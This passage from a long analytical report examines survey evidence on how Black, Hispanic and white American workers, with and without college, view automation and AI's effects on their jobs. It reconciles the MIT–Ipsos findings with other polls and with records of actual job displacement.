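| Black, no college | 53 / 70 | 52 / 75 | 47 / 53 | 24 / 52 | 37 / 47 | 35 / 24 | 51 / 37 | 36 / 35 |
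| Hispanic, no college | 53 / 65 | 41 / 69 | 35 / 53 | 19 / 41 | 40 / 35 | 24 / 19 | 47 / 40 | 40 / 24 |
| Other, no college | 47 / 52 | 34 / 70 | 32 / 47 | 17 / 34 | 40 / 32 | 25 / 17 | 41 / 40 | 31 / 25 |
| White, no college | 50 / 61 | 33 / 71 | 34 / 50 | 18 / 33 | 43 / 34 | 23 / 18 | 38 / 43 | 22 / 23 |
| Black, college | 63 / 66 | 52 / 76 | 41 / 63 | 22 / 52 | 48 / 41 | 34 / 22 | 54 / 48 | 35 / 34 |
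| Hispanic, college | 55 / 61 | 55 / 75 | 40 / 55 | 25 / 55 | 50 / 40 | 39 / 25 | 47 / 50 | 34 / 39 |
| Other, college | 61 / 60 | 42 / 70 | 37 / 61 | 23 / 42 | 48 / 37 | 29 / 23 | 46 / 48 | 27 / 29 |
| White, college | 62 / 58 | 41 / 67 | 31 / 62 | 20 / 41 | 48 / 31 | 32 / 20 | 40 / 48 | 21 / 32 |

The choice matters a great deal for pay. As printed, pay is important to 52% of Black workers without college and only 33% of white workers without it, which would be one of the largest racial differences in the survey. After the shift, the figures are 75% and 71%. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points before accounting for weighting, so there may be no difference. In the shifted figures, pay is important to between 67% and 76% of every group.

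Among workers without college, the shift reverses the gap between Black and white workers in reported employer investment in autonomy. As printed, 51% of Black workers and 38% of white workers report it. After the shift, the figures are 37% and 43%, a difference just small enough that it could be due to chance. The gap for investment in safety and comfort reverses in the opposite direction, from 37% of Black workers and 43% of white workers as printed to 47% and 34% after the shift.

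The link between education and the importance of autonomy also reverses. In the printed columns, autonomy is important to slightly fewer workers with college than without, among both white workers (31% and 34%) and Black workers (41% and 47%). After the shift, it is important to 62% of white workers with college and 50% of those without, and to 63% and 53% of Black workers. Among Hispanic workers the difference is only 2 points.

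The job satisfaction figures, from the other appendix table, change the most. Under the printed heading, Black workers without college are the most satisfied group, at 70%, compared with 61% of white workers without college. After the shift, the figures are 49% and 63%. Satisfied workers tended to be more positive about automation, so the printed figures would easily explain the optimism of Black workers without college. Their optimism is harder to explain with the shifted figures.

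The shifted figures are much more likely to be right, and nobody should quote the printed ones without a warning.

### Upward mobility under both readings

Whichever headings are right, Black workers without college valued **upward mobility** more than white workers without college, by 24% to 18% as printed and 52% to 33% after the shift. They were also more likely to say that their employer invested in it, by 36% to 22% as printed and 35% to 23% after the shift. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the difference in importance is marginal as printed, but after the shift both differences are well beyond the margin.

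Other comparisons on upward mobility are less robust. As printed, 40% of Hispanic workers without college say their employer invests in it, the highest share of any group and nearly double that of white workers without college. After the shift, the two shares are nearly equal, at 24% and 23%. Among workers with college, the share is 14 points higher for Black workers than for white workers as printed (35% and 21%), but only 2 points higher after the shift (34% and 32%). So the finding that employers invest more in Black workers' advancement holds only for those without college.

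If the shifted figures are correct, white and Hispanic workers with a college degree were more likely than those without one to report that their employers invested in their upward mobility, such as by helping with skills and careers, but Black workers were not. The shares reporting this investment were 32% with a degree and 23% without among white workers, 39% and 24% among Hispanic workers, and 34% and 35% among Black workers.

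Black and Hispanic workers reported more employer investment in upward mobility than white workers did, but they also valued it more, by an even wider margin. Subtracting investment from importance leaves a gap of 17 or 18 points for Black workers and 16 or 17 for Hispanic workers, compared with 9 or 10 for white workers. Reading the headings as printed would instead mean that, in every group, employers invested in upward mobility more often than workers cared about it.

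### Optimists and pessimists about job security

If the last column of the appendix shows the share of workers who expect automation to benefit their job security, subtracting each group's net score from it gives the share who expect harm, and the rest must be neutral. On that reading, 36% of Black workers without college expected a benefit and their net score was 14, so about 22% expected harm and 42% were neutral.

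| Group | Expect benefit (%) | Expect harm (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no college | 36 | 22 | 42 |
| Hispanic, no college | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Other, no college | 31 | 36 | 33 |
| White, no college | 22 | 30 | 48 |
| Black, college | 35 | 32 | 33 |
| Hispanic, college | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Other, college | 27 | 36 | 37 |
| White, college | 21 | 30 | 49 |

Among workers with college, Black and Hispanic workers had higher net scores than white workers because they were more likely to expect a benefit. They were less likely to be neutral, but no less likely to expect harm (32% and 33%, compared with 30%). Among workers without college, by contrast, Black and Hispanic workers were both more hopeful and less worried than white workers.

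Among Black workers, 32% of those with college expected automation to harm job security, compared with 22% of those without. About the same share of each group expected a benefit. Among white workers, neither share differed by education by more than a percentage point.

The table also shows that differences in racial mix explain part of the gap between the widely quoted 27.4% and 23.7%. If both education groups had the racial mix of the whole sample, their averages would change from 27.0% and 23.6% to about 26.1% and 24.3%. The gap would fall from 3.4 points to 1.8, so about half of it comes from the larger share of Black and Hispanic workers among those without college.

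### Do values explain the optimism?

Workers who valued upward mobility were more positive about automation. In the US regression with the most controls, they had about 1.3 times the odds of expecting automation to benefit their job security, holding constant their satisfaction, tasks, use of technology and what their employers invested in. This could partly explain the optimism of Black workers without college, who were much more likely than white workers without college to value upward mobility.

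Caring more about skills and careers can explain only a small part of the difference in the two groups' expectations, about 7% if the link is causal and equally strong in both. Multiplying the regression coefficient, 0.27 in log-odds, by the 19-point difference in importance (0.27 × 0.19) gives 0.05. The actual difference between the groups, with 36% and 22% expecting a benefit, is 0.69 in log-odds. The explanation fits Hispanic workers without college even less well. They were the most likely of all to expect a benefit, but were only 8 points more likely than white workers without college to value upward mobility.

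## National polls on losing work to technology and AI

Few other national polls show the optimism that Black and Hispanic workers expressed in the MIT–Ipsos survey. When pollsters ask workers whether they might lose their own job to technology, workers of color are usually more worried than white workers. The results by education are less consistent. Workers without a degree are clearly more worried in some polls, but in others there is hardly any difference.

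### The June 2026 Ipsos poll

Ipsos asked 1,309 employed people how AI would affect their own jobs. Only 6% expected AI to replace their job, 34% thought AI would help with some tasks, and another 34% expected no effect.

According to Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers expected AI to replace their job. If about one in eight respondents were Black, that 12% is only around 20 people, and the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. The 8-point gap is therefore probably not due to chance, but could be anywhere from 2 to 14 points.

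The summary has no separate figure for Hispanic workers, but the total allows a rough guess. If six in ten respondents were white and one in eight were Black, everyone else must have averaged about 8% for the total to be 6%. Rounding alone could put that average anywhere from 5% to 11%, and that group also includes Asian American and multiracial workers.

Among graduates, 46% hoped AI would improve their own job, compared with 19% of workers with a high school education. This gap may partly reflect graduates' greater use of AI. Four in five graduates used it at work at least occasionally, while half of the workers who earned under $50,000 and had no degree never did. Many of the less educated workers may have expected no effect from AI because they never used it. For expectations of replacement, the closest available substitute for a comparison by education is one by income. Among workers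 earning less than $50,000, 10% expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners.

Opinions about the wider economy hardly varied by race or education. About half of workers (51%) thought AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, and 6% thought it would only or mostly benefit workers.

### Gallup's question about obsolete jobs

Gallup has the longest series. It asks employed adults whether they are worried about several things happening to them personally in the near future, including "that your job will become obsolete because of technology" (Gallup, 2023). Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% were worried in August 2026, up seven points in a year. The share was 13% in 2017.

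*Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a wire report in Malay from Astro Awani, puts the share of workers worried about losing their jobs to technology in 2026 at 29% for those with a college degree and 25% for those without. For 2017 it gives 15% and 10%, but those two figures are probably reversed. Marketplace (2023) reported that workers without degrees had always been the more anxious group until that year's poll. Also, for the 2017 figures to average 13%, the group at 15% must have made up about 60% of workers, and most American workers in 2017 had no degree.

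If the writer also swapped the groups for 2026, workers without a degree are still slightly more worried. The same check doesn't work here, because 27% is midway between 25% and 29%. Either way, the 4-point gap is too small to mean much. Gallup (2026) lists 600 adults for half of the August sample, so the whole sample probably included around 600 workers, and the margin of error on a difference between two equal groups of them would be about 7 points. The gap by age is much larger, with more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 worried, compared with one in five of those aged 45 and over.

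The change over time is better established than the current gap. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that the share of college graduates who were worried rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in August 2023, while the share among workers without a degree stayed at about 24%. ChatGPT came out in between, and Gallup suggested that people no longer thought only of robots in warehouses and factories. More recent Gallup data fit this explanation. In most surveys from 2023 to 2026, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as others to report acute concern about displacement. Graduates use AI more than other workers, so they make up a large part of this group.

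Gallup has the longest series of polls on losing work to technology, but its 2023 article compares workers by education, age, income and sex and doesn't compare them by race.

### Polls without group figures

Several other recent polls show how common the worry is but add little about race or education.

HarrisX and Merit America, a nonprofit that trains workers, surveyed 3,048 lower-wage workers online between October 28 and November 11, 2025. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* reports that 49% thought they could lose their job to AI and 56% thought they might have to change jobs. Ipsos' figure for workers earning less than $50,000 was 10%. Most of this difference must come from the question, because far more people agree that something could happen than that it will. The Axios article reports that men and workers under 45 were more positive about AI, but it doesn't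 break down the HarrisX results by race or education.

In June 2026, the news service The Center Square polled 2,225 registered voters about AI replacing jobs. The radio station AM 1460 The Answer reported the results in *Poll: 70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs*. About 40% of voters with a high school education or less were very concerned, as were about 38% of those without a college degree. According to the article, less educated people were more concerned, but the two education groups overlap, and the sample included people who weren't working.

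The Pew poll of 3,488 adults in the same month asked about jobs in the country, but its results were broken down only by age. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 rose by only 3 points. In October 2026, *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported that 83% of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Pew's respondents could also answer that AI wouldn't make much difference or that they weren't sure, and about a quarter did, so Elon's higher figure doesn't show that expectations had worsened since June.

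### A poll from two months before the MIT survey

In the most useful poll for comparison, from November 2023, 24% of workers of color and 6% of white workers were "very concerned" about AI eliminating their jobs. The figures come from the Heldrich Center's *U.S. Workers Assess the Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (2024), part of the Rutgers survey series mentioned earlier. The New Jersey Business and Industry Association (NJBIA) reported them correctly in a published summary.

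NJBIA wrongly reported that 36% of workers without a four-year degree and 20% of those with one were "very concerned". These percentages include people who were only somewhat concerned, and the shares who were very concerned were 18% and 5%. NJBIA also wrote that 23% of workers of color and 11% of white workers strongly agreed that they needed more technological skills. In the original, those shares are 32% and 16%, while 23% of all workers strongly agreed and 11% strongly disagreed.

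The Rutgers researchers interviewed people from November 17 to 19, 2023, two months before the MIT survey. They asked 677 employed people to think about employers' use of AI now or in the future, and how concerned they were about "the possibility that my job/occupation will be eliminated". Other questions went to the whole labor force sample of 737 and covered jobs in general and the economy. These are the shares who were very concerned:

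| Very concerned about (%) | Workers of color | White | No four-year degree | Four-year degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI eliminating own job | 24 | 6 | 18 | 5 |
| Own job security | 20 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Effect of AI on jobs | 34 | 25 | 35 | 21 |
| Effect of technology, such as automation, on jobs | 28 | 18 | 28 | 13 |
| Unemployment rate | 32 | 12 | 25 | 13 |
| Supporting self and family | 50 | 33 | 50 | 25 |
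| Cost of living | 67 | 67 | 73 | 57 |

Including those who were somewhat concerned, 43% of workers of color and 20% of white workers were concerned about AI eliminating their own job. The sample had only 266 workers of color, so the 18-point difference in the first row has a margin of error of about 7 points, but even the low end of that range, about 11 points, would be a large gap.

"Workers of color" here means everyone except non-Hispanic white people. This definition doesn't explain the contrast with the MIT survey, even though workers in that survey's "other" category were pessimistic. Pooling the Black, Hispanic and other workers in the MIT table gives a net score for job security of about 5, still well above the −9 of white workers.

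### Earlier polls

NBC Los Angeles reported that 24% of workers in a CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll from the early days of ChatGPT were worried that AI would make their job obsolete. Workers of color, younger workers and those on lower salaries were more concerned than others.

Older results are more mixed. The polling company Nielsen Scarborough conducted the survey behind the Joint Center's *Racial Differences on the Future of Work*. As noted earlier, only Asian Americans stood out in their views of automation in that survey. But Black Americans were the most likely to support free college or training as a response to job displacement, at 85%, compared with 78% of Asian Americans, 75% of Latinos and 70% of white Americans. This is weak evidence of fear of losing work, because people can want help for displaced workers without expecting to lose their own jobs.

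On education, the older polls described earlier were fairly consistent, with more negative views among less educated and poorer people.

### Did opinion change between 2024 and 2026?

Black workers were optimistic about job security in January 2024 but more likely than white workers to expect replacement in June 2026. The simplest explanation is that opinion changed. The share of adults in Pew's polls who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by 7 points over this period, and Gallup's measure of worry rose from 20% to 27% in the last year alone. Sanders (2026), writing about a Gallup poll from February 2026, described growing alarm about new technologies replacing jobs. Americans' general attitudes to AI changed less steadily, improving for two years before becoming less favorable in 2026, according to a separate annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University.

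But the racial gap existed before the MIT survey. A change of opinion could explain the results only if workers of color were much more worried than white workers in November 2023, more optimistic by January 2024, and more pessimistic again by 2026. Nothing in the other polls suggests such a swing. Rising worry may explain why pessimism is higher overall in the 2026 polls, but it can't explain why the order of the groups is reversed.

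### Does "AI" frighten people more than "automation"?

The MIT researchers asked about "automation and new technology", while most of the later polls are about AI. Black and Hispanic workers might welcome automation and new technology but fear AI.

The Heldrich Center survey allows a fairly direct comparison of concern about automation and AI, because the same people rated both. The share of workers of color who were very concerned was 10 points higher than that of white workers for technology such as automation, and 9 points higher for AI. Both groups were more likely to be very concerned about AI. Workers of color were also more likely to agree a lot that new technologies eliminate more jobs than they create (24%, compared with 14% of white workers).

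This test is limited because the questions concerned jobs in general and because people who rate two similar items in one list tend to give similar answers. But when the American Staffing Association's 2023 poll asked workers about their own jobs, Black and Hispanic workers were much more likely than white workers to think automation could easily replace them. The choice between "AI" and "automation" therefore explains little of the racial contrast.

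The wording matters more for education, but accounting for it widens the disagreement between the polls and the MIT survey. The share of workers who were very or somewhat concerned about AI was 6 points higher among those without a four-year degree than among graduates (73% and 67%), but for automation the gap was 17 points (70% and 53%). Since the MIT researchers used the word "automation", one would expect their survey to show more pessimism among less educated workers than a poll about AI would.

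### Can a group be more hopeful and more worried?

Graduates in Pew's October 2024 survey were both more hopeful and more worried than other workers. Black workers don't appear to have differed from white workers in the same way. In the previous section's estimates, which assume that the last column of the MIT appendix is what it appears to be, about 36% of Black workers expected automation to benefit their job security and 26% expected harm, compared with 21% and 30% of white workers. Black workers were therefore more hopeful and slightly less likely to expect harm.

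These figures are still compatible with the Ipsos poll, because Black workers could be less likely than white workers to expect harm but more likely to expect to lose their jobs. The 12% of Black workers who expected AI to replace them could all have been among the 26% who expected harm, and the 4% of white workers among the 30%. In that case, nearly half of the pessimistic Black workers would expect to lose their jobs, compared with about one in seven of the pessimistic white workers. No survey has asked the same people both questions, so the actual overlap is unknown.

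The Rutgers result is harder to reconcile with the MIT survey. In the Rutgers survey, 43% of workers of color were concerned about AI eliminating their job, but only about 29% of the comparable group in the MIT survey expected automation to harm their job security. If both figures hold for the same population, at least 14% of workers of color were concerned about losing their job to AI but didn't expect automation to make it less secure.

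### Can people expect replacement and still be optimistic?

The same person might well give both answers. A warehouse order picker whose employer has bought robots and whose business is growing might think his job is safer than it was, but also know that a better robot could do all of his work one day. He could tell the MIT researchers that automation is good for his job security and tell a pollster that he's somewhat concerned about losing his job to it.

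The American Staffing Association's poll shows that many workers see automation as both a threat to their own job and a good thing for workers. Among Black workers, 57% thought automation could easily replace their job and 67% called it a good thing for workers. These figures add up to 124%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of Black workers held both views. The same calculation gives a minimum of 16% for Hispanic workers. Among white workers, the figures were 39% and 55%, so it is possible that none held both views.

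This explanation only partly works, because a worker can call automation good for workers in general without calling it good for his own job security. Someone who is certain that AI will replace him can hardly say it makes his job more secure. The explanation works for people who think replacement is possible, which includes most of the workers in the Rutgers survey but not the 12% in the Ipsos poll.

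The MIT researchers asked whether automation would make job security better or worse, while most of the polls measure how worried people are. In the Rutgers survey, workers of color were more concerned than white workers about unemployment and about their own job security in general, so they probably felt less secure to begin with. A worker in a precarious job may think new technology could improve it and still worry more than a colleague who feels secure but expects technology to make things slightly worse.

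Workers who see the same risk of being replaced will also worry more if they have no savings. Among workers of color, 50% were very concerned about supporting themselves and their families, compared with 33% of white workers. This could explain some of the racial gap in the polls about worry, but not the gap in the Ipsos poll, where people predicted what would happen.

A tendency to choose agreeable or emphatic answers could also have raised the optimism and worry that Black and Hispanic workers reported. In the Rutgers survey, 28% of workers of color and 11% of white workers said they knew a lot about how AI might change jobs. But the same share of both groups was very concerned about the cost of living, so workers of color didn't give stronger answers to every question. The Ipsos question also offered five distinct predictions rather than a statement to agree or disagree with. Answering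 habits may have exaggerated some of the gaps but are unlikely to have produced all of them.

### The disagreement about education

The polls contradict the MIT survey less on education than on race. In the MIT data, education made only a small difference to optimism about job security after adjusting for racial mix. Gallup's figures of 24% and 20%, from five months earlier, are consistent with a difference close to zero. Ipsos found that graduates were more hopeful about AI improving their job, which also fits the MIT scores for upward mobility, where graduates were far more positive.

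The Rutgers survey is the exception: 36% of workers without a four-year degree were concerned about AI eliminating their job, compared with 20% of graduates. Differences in racial mix don't explain much of this gap. In the MIT sample, the share of workers who weren't white was 8 points higher among those without college. If the difference were similar in the Rutgers sample, the survey's 23-point racial gap would account for about 2 of the 16 points.

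Money probably explains more of the difference by education. In the Rutgers survey, 45% of workers with household incomes under $50,000 were concerned about AI eliminating their job, compared with 18% of those with $100,000 or more, a bigger gap than the one by education. Workers without a degree were also twice as likely as graduates to be very concerned about supporting themselves and their families. They may fear losing their job more because they are less able to afford it, even if they think it no more likely to happen. But Gallup also asked about worry and found a much smaller gap, so money can't fully explain the difference. Small samples may account for part of the discrepancy between the two polls.

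## Whether attitudes follow the actual risk of job loss

In most polls, workers of color are more worried than white workers about losing their jobs, but in the MIT–Ipsos survey Black and Hispanic workers were more hopeful than white workers. Actual job losses mostly match the worry. Black workers have been more likely than white workers to expect to lose their jobs, and more likely to lose them. However, most of this evidence covers job loss for any reason, not just technology.

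### The percent chance of losing one's job

Phrases such as "very likely" mean different things to different people, so some economists ask for a number instead. Dominitz and Manski (1996), in *Perceptions of Economic Insecurity*, analyzed the Survey of Economic Expectations, a national telephone survey that asked for "the percent chance that you will lose your job" in the next 12 months. Among 2,060 people in the labor force in 1994 and 1995, most felt fairly safe and the median answer was 5%, but a minority who felt very unsafe raised the mean to 18%.

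| Group | Mean expected chance (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 24 | 20 |
| White men | 15 | 5 |
| Black women | 25 | 10 |
| White women | 19 | 5 |
| Men, high school or less | 20 | 5 |
| Men, bachelor's degree | 15 | 5 |
| Women, high school or less | 23 | 5 |
| Women, bachelor's degree | 18 | 5 |

The sample included only 62 Black men and 84 Black women, so the racial gaps in the means have margins of error of about 6 points. The gap is therefore clear among men but doubtful among women.

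The means also include 88 unemployed people, whom Dominitz and Manski counted as having a 100% chance of job loss. Without them, the overall mean would be about 14%. Unemployment was higher among Black workers, so counting unemployed people this way must have widened the racial gap. But the gap also appears without the unemployed. Manski and Straub (1999), in *Worker Perceptions of Job Insecurity in the Mid-1990s*, used employed people's answers to the same survey, with 3,600 interviews up to early 1998, and found that Black workers' expected chance of job loss was nearly double that of white workers. Expected job loss also fell with schooling, and better educated workers were more confident of finding a good replacement job. However, race, schooling, age, sex, type of employer and year together explained only a small part of the differences between individuals.

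The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, shows a similar racial gap over a much longer period. In 1977 and 1978, 13% of Black full-time workers and 7% of white ones thought they were very or fairly likely to lose their job within a year. In 2010 and 2012, soon after a deep recession, the figures were 17.5% and 9%. In those later years, about 15% of workers with a high school education thought they were likely to lose their job, compared with 6% of those with a college degree.

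### Whether the expectations came true

Dominitz and Manski could not follow the same people over time, so they compared what each group expected in 1994 with what a new sample of the same group reported in 1995. The people in the new sample reported whether they had been without a job and looking for work at any time in the past year.

| Group | Expected job loss, 1994 (%) | Out of work and looking, reported in 1995 (%) |
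|---|---|---|
| Black men | 24 | 24 |
| White men | 14 | 17 |
| Black women | 21 | 33 |
| White women | 20 | 16 |
| Men, high school or less | 18 | 25 |
| Men, bachelor's degree | 13 | 16 |
| Women, high school or less | 23 | 21 |
| Women, bachelor's degree | 19 | 13 |

With men and women combined, Black workers expected a job-loss rate of about 22% and experienced one of about 29%. For white workers, both figures were about 17%. Black workers' greater insecurity was therefore justified, and they may even have underestimated their risk. However, the 29% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points because there were only about 70 Black respondents a year.

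The education gap was also larger in the outcomes than in people's expectations, at 9 points compared with 5 among men and 8 compared with 4 among women. These differences are within the margin of error as well, and the two questions don't match exactly. Someone who quit or had just started looking for a first job would count as out of work in the second question, but someone who lost a job and started another the next day would not.

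### Who has lost jobs since 1981

The Displaced Worker Survey, a supplement to the government's main labor force survey, provides better evidence on actual job loss. Displacement is a permanent layoff because the employer no longer needs the job, not because of anything the worker did. In *Unequally Insecure*, Wrigley-Field and Seltzer (2020) used the survey to compare Black and white workers from 1981 to 2017.

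Black workers had the higher displacement rate in nearly every period. The gap narrowed during the 1990s but has since doubled among women and tripled among men. Lacking a college degree used to predict displacement better than being Black did, but this reversed during the 1990s.

Wrigley-Field and Seltzer found little evidence that the gap was growing because Black workers held jobs in declining occupations and industries, although public-sector jobs protected Black workers less than they once had. They cite earlier research suggesting other causes. For example, Black managers may find it harder to demonstrate their skills to white executives when the two groups have separate professional networks. In discrimination cases that Ohio's civil rights commission verified, some private employers had presented discriminatory firings as cost-cutting.

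Black workers also tend to fare worse after losing a job. Wrigley-Field and Seltzer review research in which displaced workers who weren't white were about 10 percentage points less likely to have a new job afterwards than white workers of the same age, sex, education and time in the old job. They also cite a finding that Black workers felt less secure than white workers with similar jobs, qualifications and histories of job loss, although this gap had narrowed more recently. That extra insecurity looks reasonable given the displacement figures.

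The polls described earlier, in which workers of color worried more about losing work to AI, are therefore consistent with the job-loss record. The MIT–Ipsos result is the one that needs explaining.

### More recent expectations

In *Workers' Perceptions of Earnings Growth and Employment Risk*, Koşar and van der Klaauw (2023) used ten years of data from the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run monthly since 2013. They found that people thought a layoff was more likely when local unemployment was higher. Workers who weren't white and workers without a degree were also more uncertain about their future earnings. The paper's review of earlier research describes a similar pattern in the 1990s, when white workers and graduates had lower expectations of job loss.

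Graduates have since lost some of their advantage in confidence, at least about the economy. Quartz (2026) reported that survey respondents' average estimate of the chance that US unemployment would be higher in a year rose above 43% in the spring. The estimate rose most among the most educated and highest-paid respondents, although people with less education and lower incomes had been more pessimistic for most of the survey's history. Graduates seem more fearful than their employment so far warrants, since the article also reports that they were still nearly 12 points more likely to be employed than people without a degree.

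These answers are about national unemployment, and people are usually less worried about their own jobs. *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels* (Derby, 2026) reports that worry about future national unemployment in October was the highest since April 2020. People's perceived chance of losing their own job had also risen but was still relatively low.

### Fear of automation by education

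The evidence so far concerns job loss in general. Cao and Song (2024), in *An incoming threat*, linked insecurity more directly to technology, using General Social Survey data to show that employees in industries with high automation potential were more likely to feel insecure about their jobs. This suggests that workers have some idea of what machines could do, but industries with many automatable jobs could also be insecure for other reasons, such as foreign competition.

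Two years before the MIT survey, less educated workers were more afraid of losing work to automation. In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh (2023) asked 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer in their paper, *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, was about 36%. People who hadn't finished high school put their chance at 56%, compared with 32% for those with a college degree.

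The gap is much smaller between everyone with a degree and everyone without one. If four in ten respondents had a degree, those without one must have averaged about 38% for the overall figure to be 36%. The two groups would then differ by 6 points, compared with 24 between the top and bottom of the education scale.

Fear also varied plausibly by occupation, averaging 47% in food preparation and serving, slightly less in production and transport, and just over 20% in community and social services. Among the top tenth of earners, those under 40 put their chance of losing their job to automation at nearly 50%, and older ones at less than 30%. So some well-paid workers were afraid of automation before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

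Nobody can check these forecasts before 2032. Golin and Rauh also compared their occupational averages with those from a 2020 survey that asked the same question. The correlation across detailed occupations was only 0.35, which suggests that such averages are a poor guide to the risk in any particular job.

### Which jobs automation may displace

Industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the parts of the United States most exposed to them, according to work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo cited in *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, a student journal article. Wrigley-Field and Seltzer's review doesn't separate technology from other causes of displacement, but it describes displacement in the 1970s and 1980s as largely affecting blue-collar jobs in industries such as manufacturing, before spreading to white-collar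 professionals in the 1990s.

The most detailed figures by race come from the consultancy McKinsey, whose Institute for Economic Mobility published projections to 2035 in November 2026. As Gioino (2026) reports in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, McKinsey expects automation to take over an average of 21% of current US work hours, with about the same share for each racial group. The groups differ in how many of those automated hours would be displaced, meaning employers would need fewer people. In the rest of the automated hours, technology would support the worker.

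The second column below multiplies the displaced share by 21% to give a share of all hours worked.

| Group | Displaced share of automated hours (%) | Displaced share of all hours (%) | Projected growth in total hours, 2025–2035 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 41 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| White | 37 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Asian | 36 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

The difference between Black and white workers is about six hours in every thousand, spread over a decade. Few people could notice a difference that small from their own experience, and it is well within the uncertainty of any forecast about technology in 2035. The headline figure is that Black and Latino workers are about 20% more likely than white workers to need a new occupation. McKinsey expects about 11 million people, or roughly 7% of American workers, to need one, so the difference would be only one or two percentage points.

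McKinsey attributes the gap to the jobs people hold. Black and Latino workers spend a larger share of their hours on standardized tasks that are easy to check and do little harm when they go wrong, such as answering a routine billing question. Black workers are also overrepresented in all six occupations with the steepest projected declines in demand. Latino workers hold 43% of jobs as hand packers and packagers, 2.3 times their share of the workforce.

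A projection based on occupations misses any inequality within them. If a company needs eight clerks instead of ten, the forecast gives every clerk the same risk, even if the manager is more likely to let some go than others. Wrigley-Field and Seltzer's results suggest that this matters, because differences in occupation and industry explained little of the growing racial gap in past displacement. The real disparity could therefore be considerably larger than McKinsey projected.

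Earlier McKinsey work also raised a concern about promotion. Work Shift's *AI may narrow gateways to the middle class for Black workers* reports that generative AI threatens some jobs through which people move up, including entry-level coding and supervisory positions in offices and production. If workers' expectations followed this forecast, Black workers would be more pessimistic than white workers about upward mobility. In the MIT–Ipsos survey, Black workers were more hopeful than white workers, clearly so among those without college.

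### Does AI explain the education result?

Robots mainly took over physical work in factories, but generative AI can write, summarize and program, which many graduates do for a living. Graduates in the MIT–Ipsos survey were slightly more pessimistic about job security, possibly in response to this. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Golin and Rauh found the opposite pattern before ChatGPT's release and the MIT–Ipsos survey took place a year after it.

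Some evidence suggests that the threat is real, at least for people starting their careers. Gioino cites Stanford researchers who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in some highly exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. Hartley and colleagues, however, found no significant effect on openings or layoffs in exposed occupations.

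But the MIT data themselves don't fit the explanation well. If AI had made graduates pessimistic, it should have affected white graduates too, and their net score was only a point below that of white workers without college. Office workers should also have been more pessimistic than people in physical jobs. Armstrong and colleagues give net scores for job security by type of job, apparently for all nine countries together:

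| Routine tasks | Problem-solving | Office jobs | Physical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 5 | 2 |
| High | Low | −5 | −6 |
| Low | High | 9 | 12 |
| High | High | 25 | 21.5 |

Office workers scored higher in three of the four comparisons, and all the differences were small. "Office jobs" covers four in five workers in the survey, so it may hide a more pessimistic group, perhaps programmers and translators.

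Exposure is also different from displacement, since AI may be able to do many of a lawyer's tasks without reducing the number of lawyers. McKinsey projects that lower-wage workers will be 7.6 times as likely as higher-wage workers to need a new occupation. Among those who may have to switch, about 10% of workers earning less than $38,000 could move directly into a growing job with little retraining and no pay cut, compared with almost 40% in the top wage bracket. If these projections are roughly right, workers without a degree still have more reason than graduates to fear losing their jobs, even though graduates have more reason to expect their work to change.

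### Why Black and Hispanic workers might be more optimistic

A lower risk of job loss can't explain the racial result, at least for Black workers, because their risk has been higher. Armstrong and colleagues left the result unexplained.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point difference between Black and white workers without college. The margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, based on the estimated shares of optimists and pessimists given earlier and before accounting for weighting. Chance is much harder to rule out for graduates. The Black–white difference among them is 12 points, about the same as its margin of error. When Black and Hispanic graduates are combined, the gap is 11 points, which does exceed the margin of about 9.

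The people who agreed to take the Ipsos survey might still have been unusual, since Black and Hispanic workers who answer long questionnaires about technology may like it more than those who don't. But the American Staffing Association's poll, which used a different sample, also found Black and Hispanic workers more likely than white workers to call automation good for workers, so the result isn't limited to the people Ipsos reached.

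Age and occupation explain very little of the difference in attitudes. In Armstrong and colleagues' US regressions, each additional year of age lowered the composite score by at most 0.002 points on a five-point scale. Even if white workers were ten years older on average, age would account for only 0.02 points. Among workers without college, Black workers scored an average of 13 points higher than white workers across the five net scores, which would correspond to roughly 0.13 points or more on the five-point scale.

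Workers in production and warehousing have 19% higher odds of expecting automation to benefit their job security. If Black workers were 20 percentage points more likely than white workers to hold such jobs, this would explain about 5% of the gap in expectations between Black and white workers without college. Problem-solving is associated with 1.9 times the odds, but a 20-point racial difference in problem-solving would still explain only about a fifth of the gap. The survey's appendix probably can't show whether such a difference exists, because its problem-solving column appears to contain different data.

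If Black and Hispanic workers were more optimistic about the future in general, they would score higher on everything, and they nearly did. Black workers scored higher than white workers with the same education on all five aspects of the job, and Hispanic workers did too, except on upward mobility among graduates. But the gaps varied in size. Among workers without college, Black workers were 22 points ahead of white workers on job security but only 8 or 9 points ahead on safety and upward mobility.

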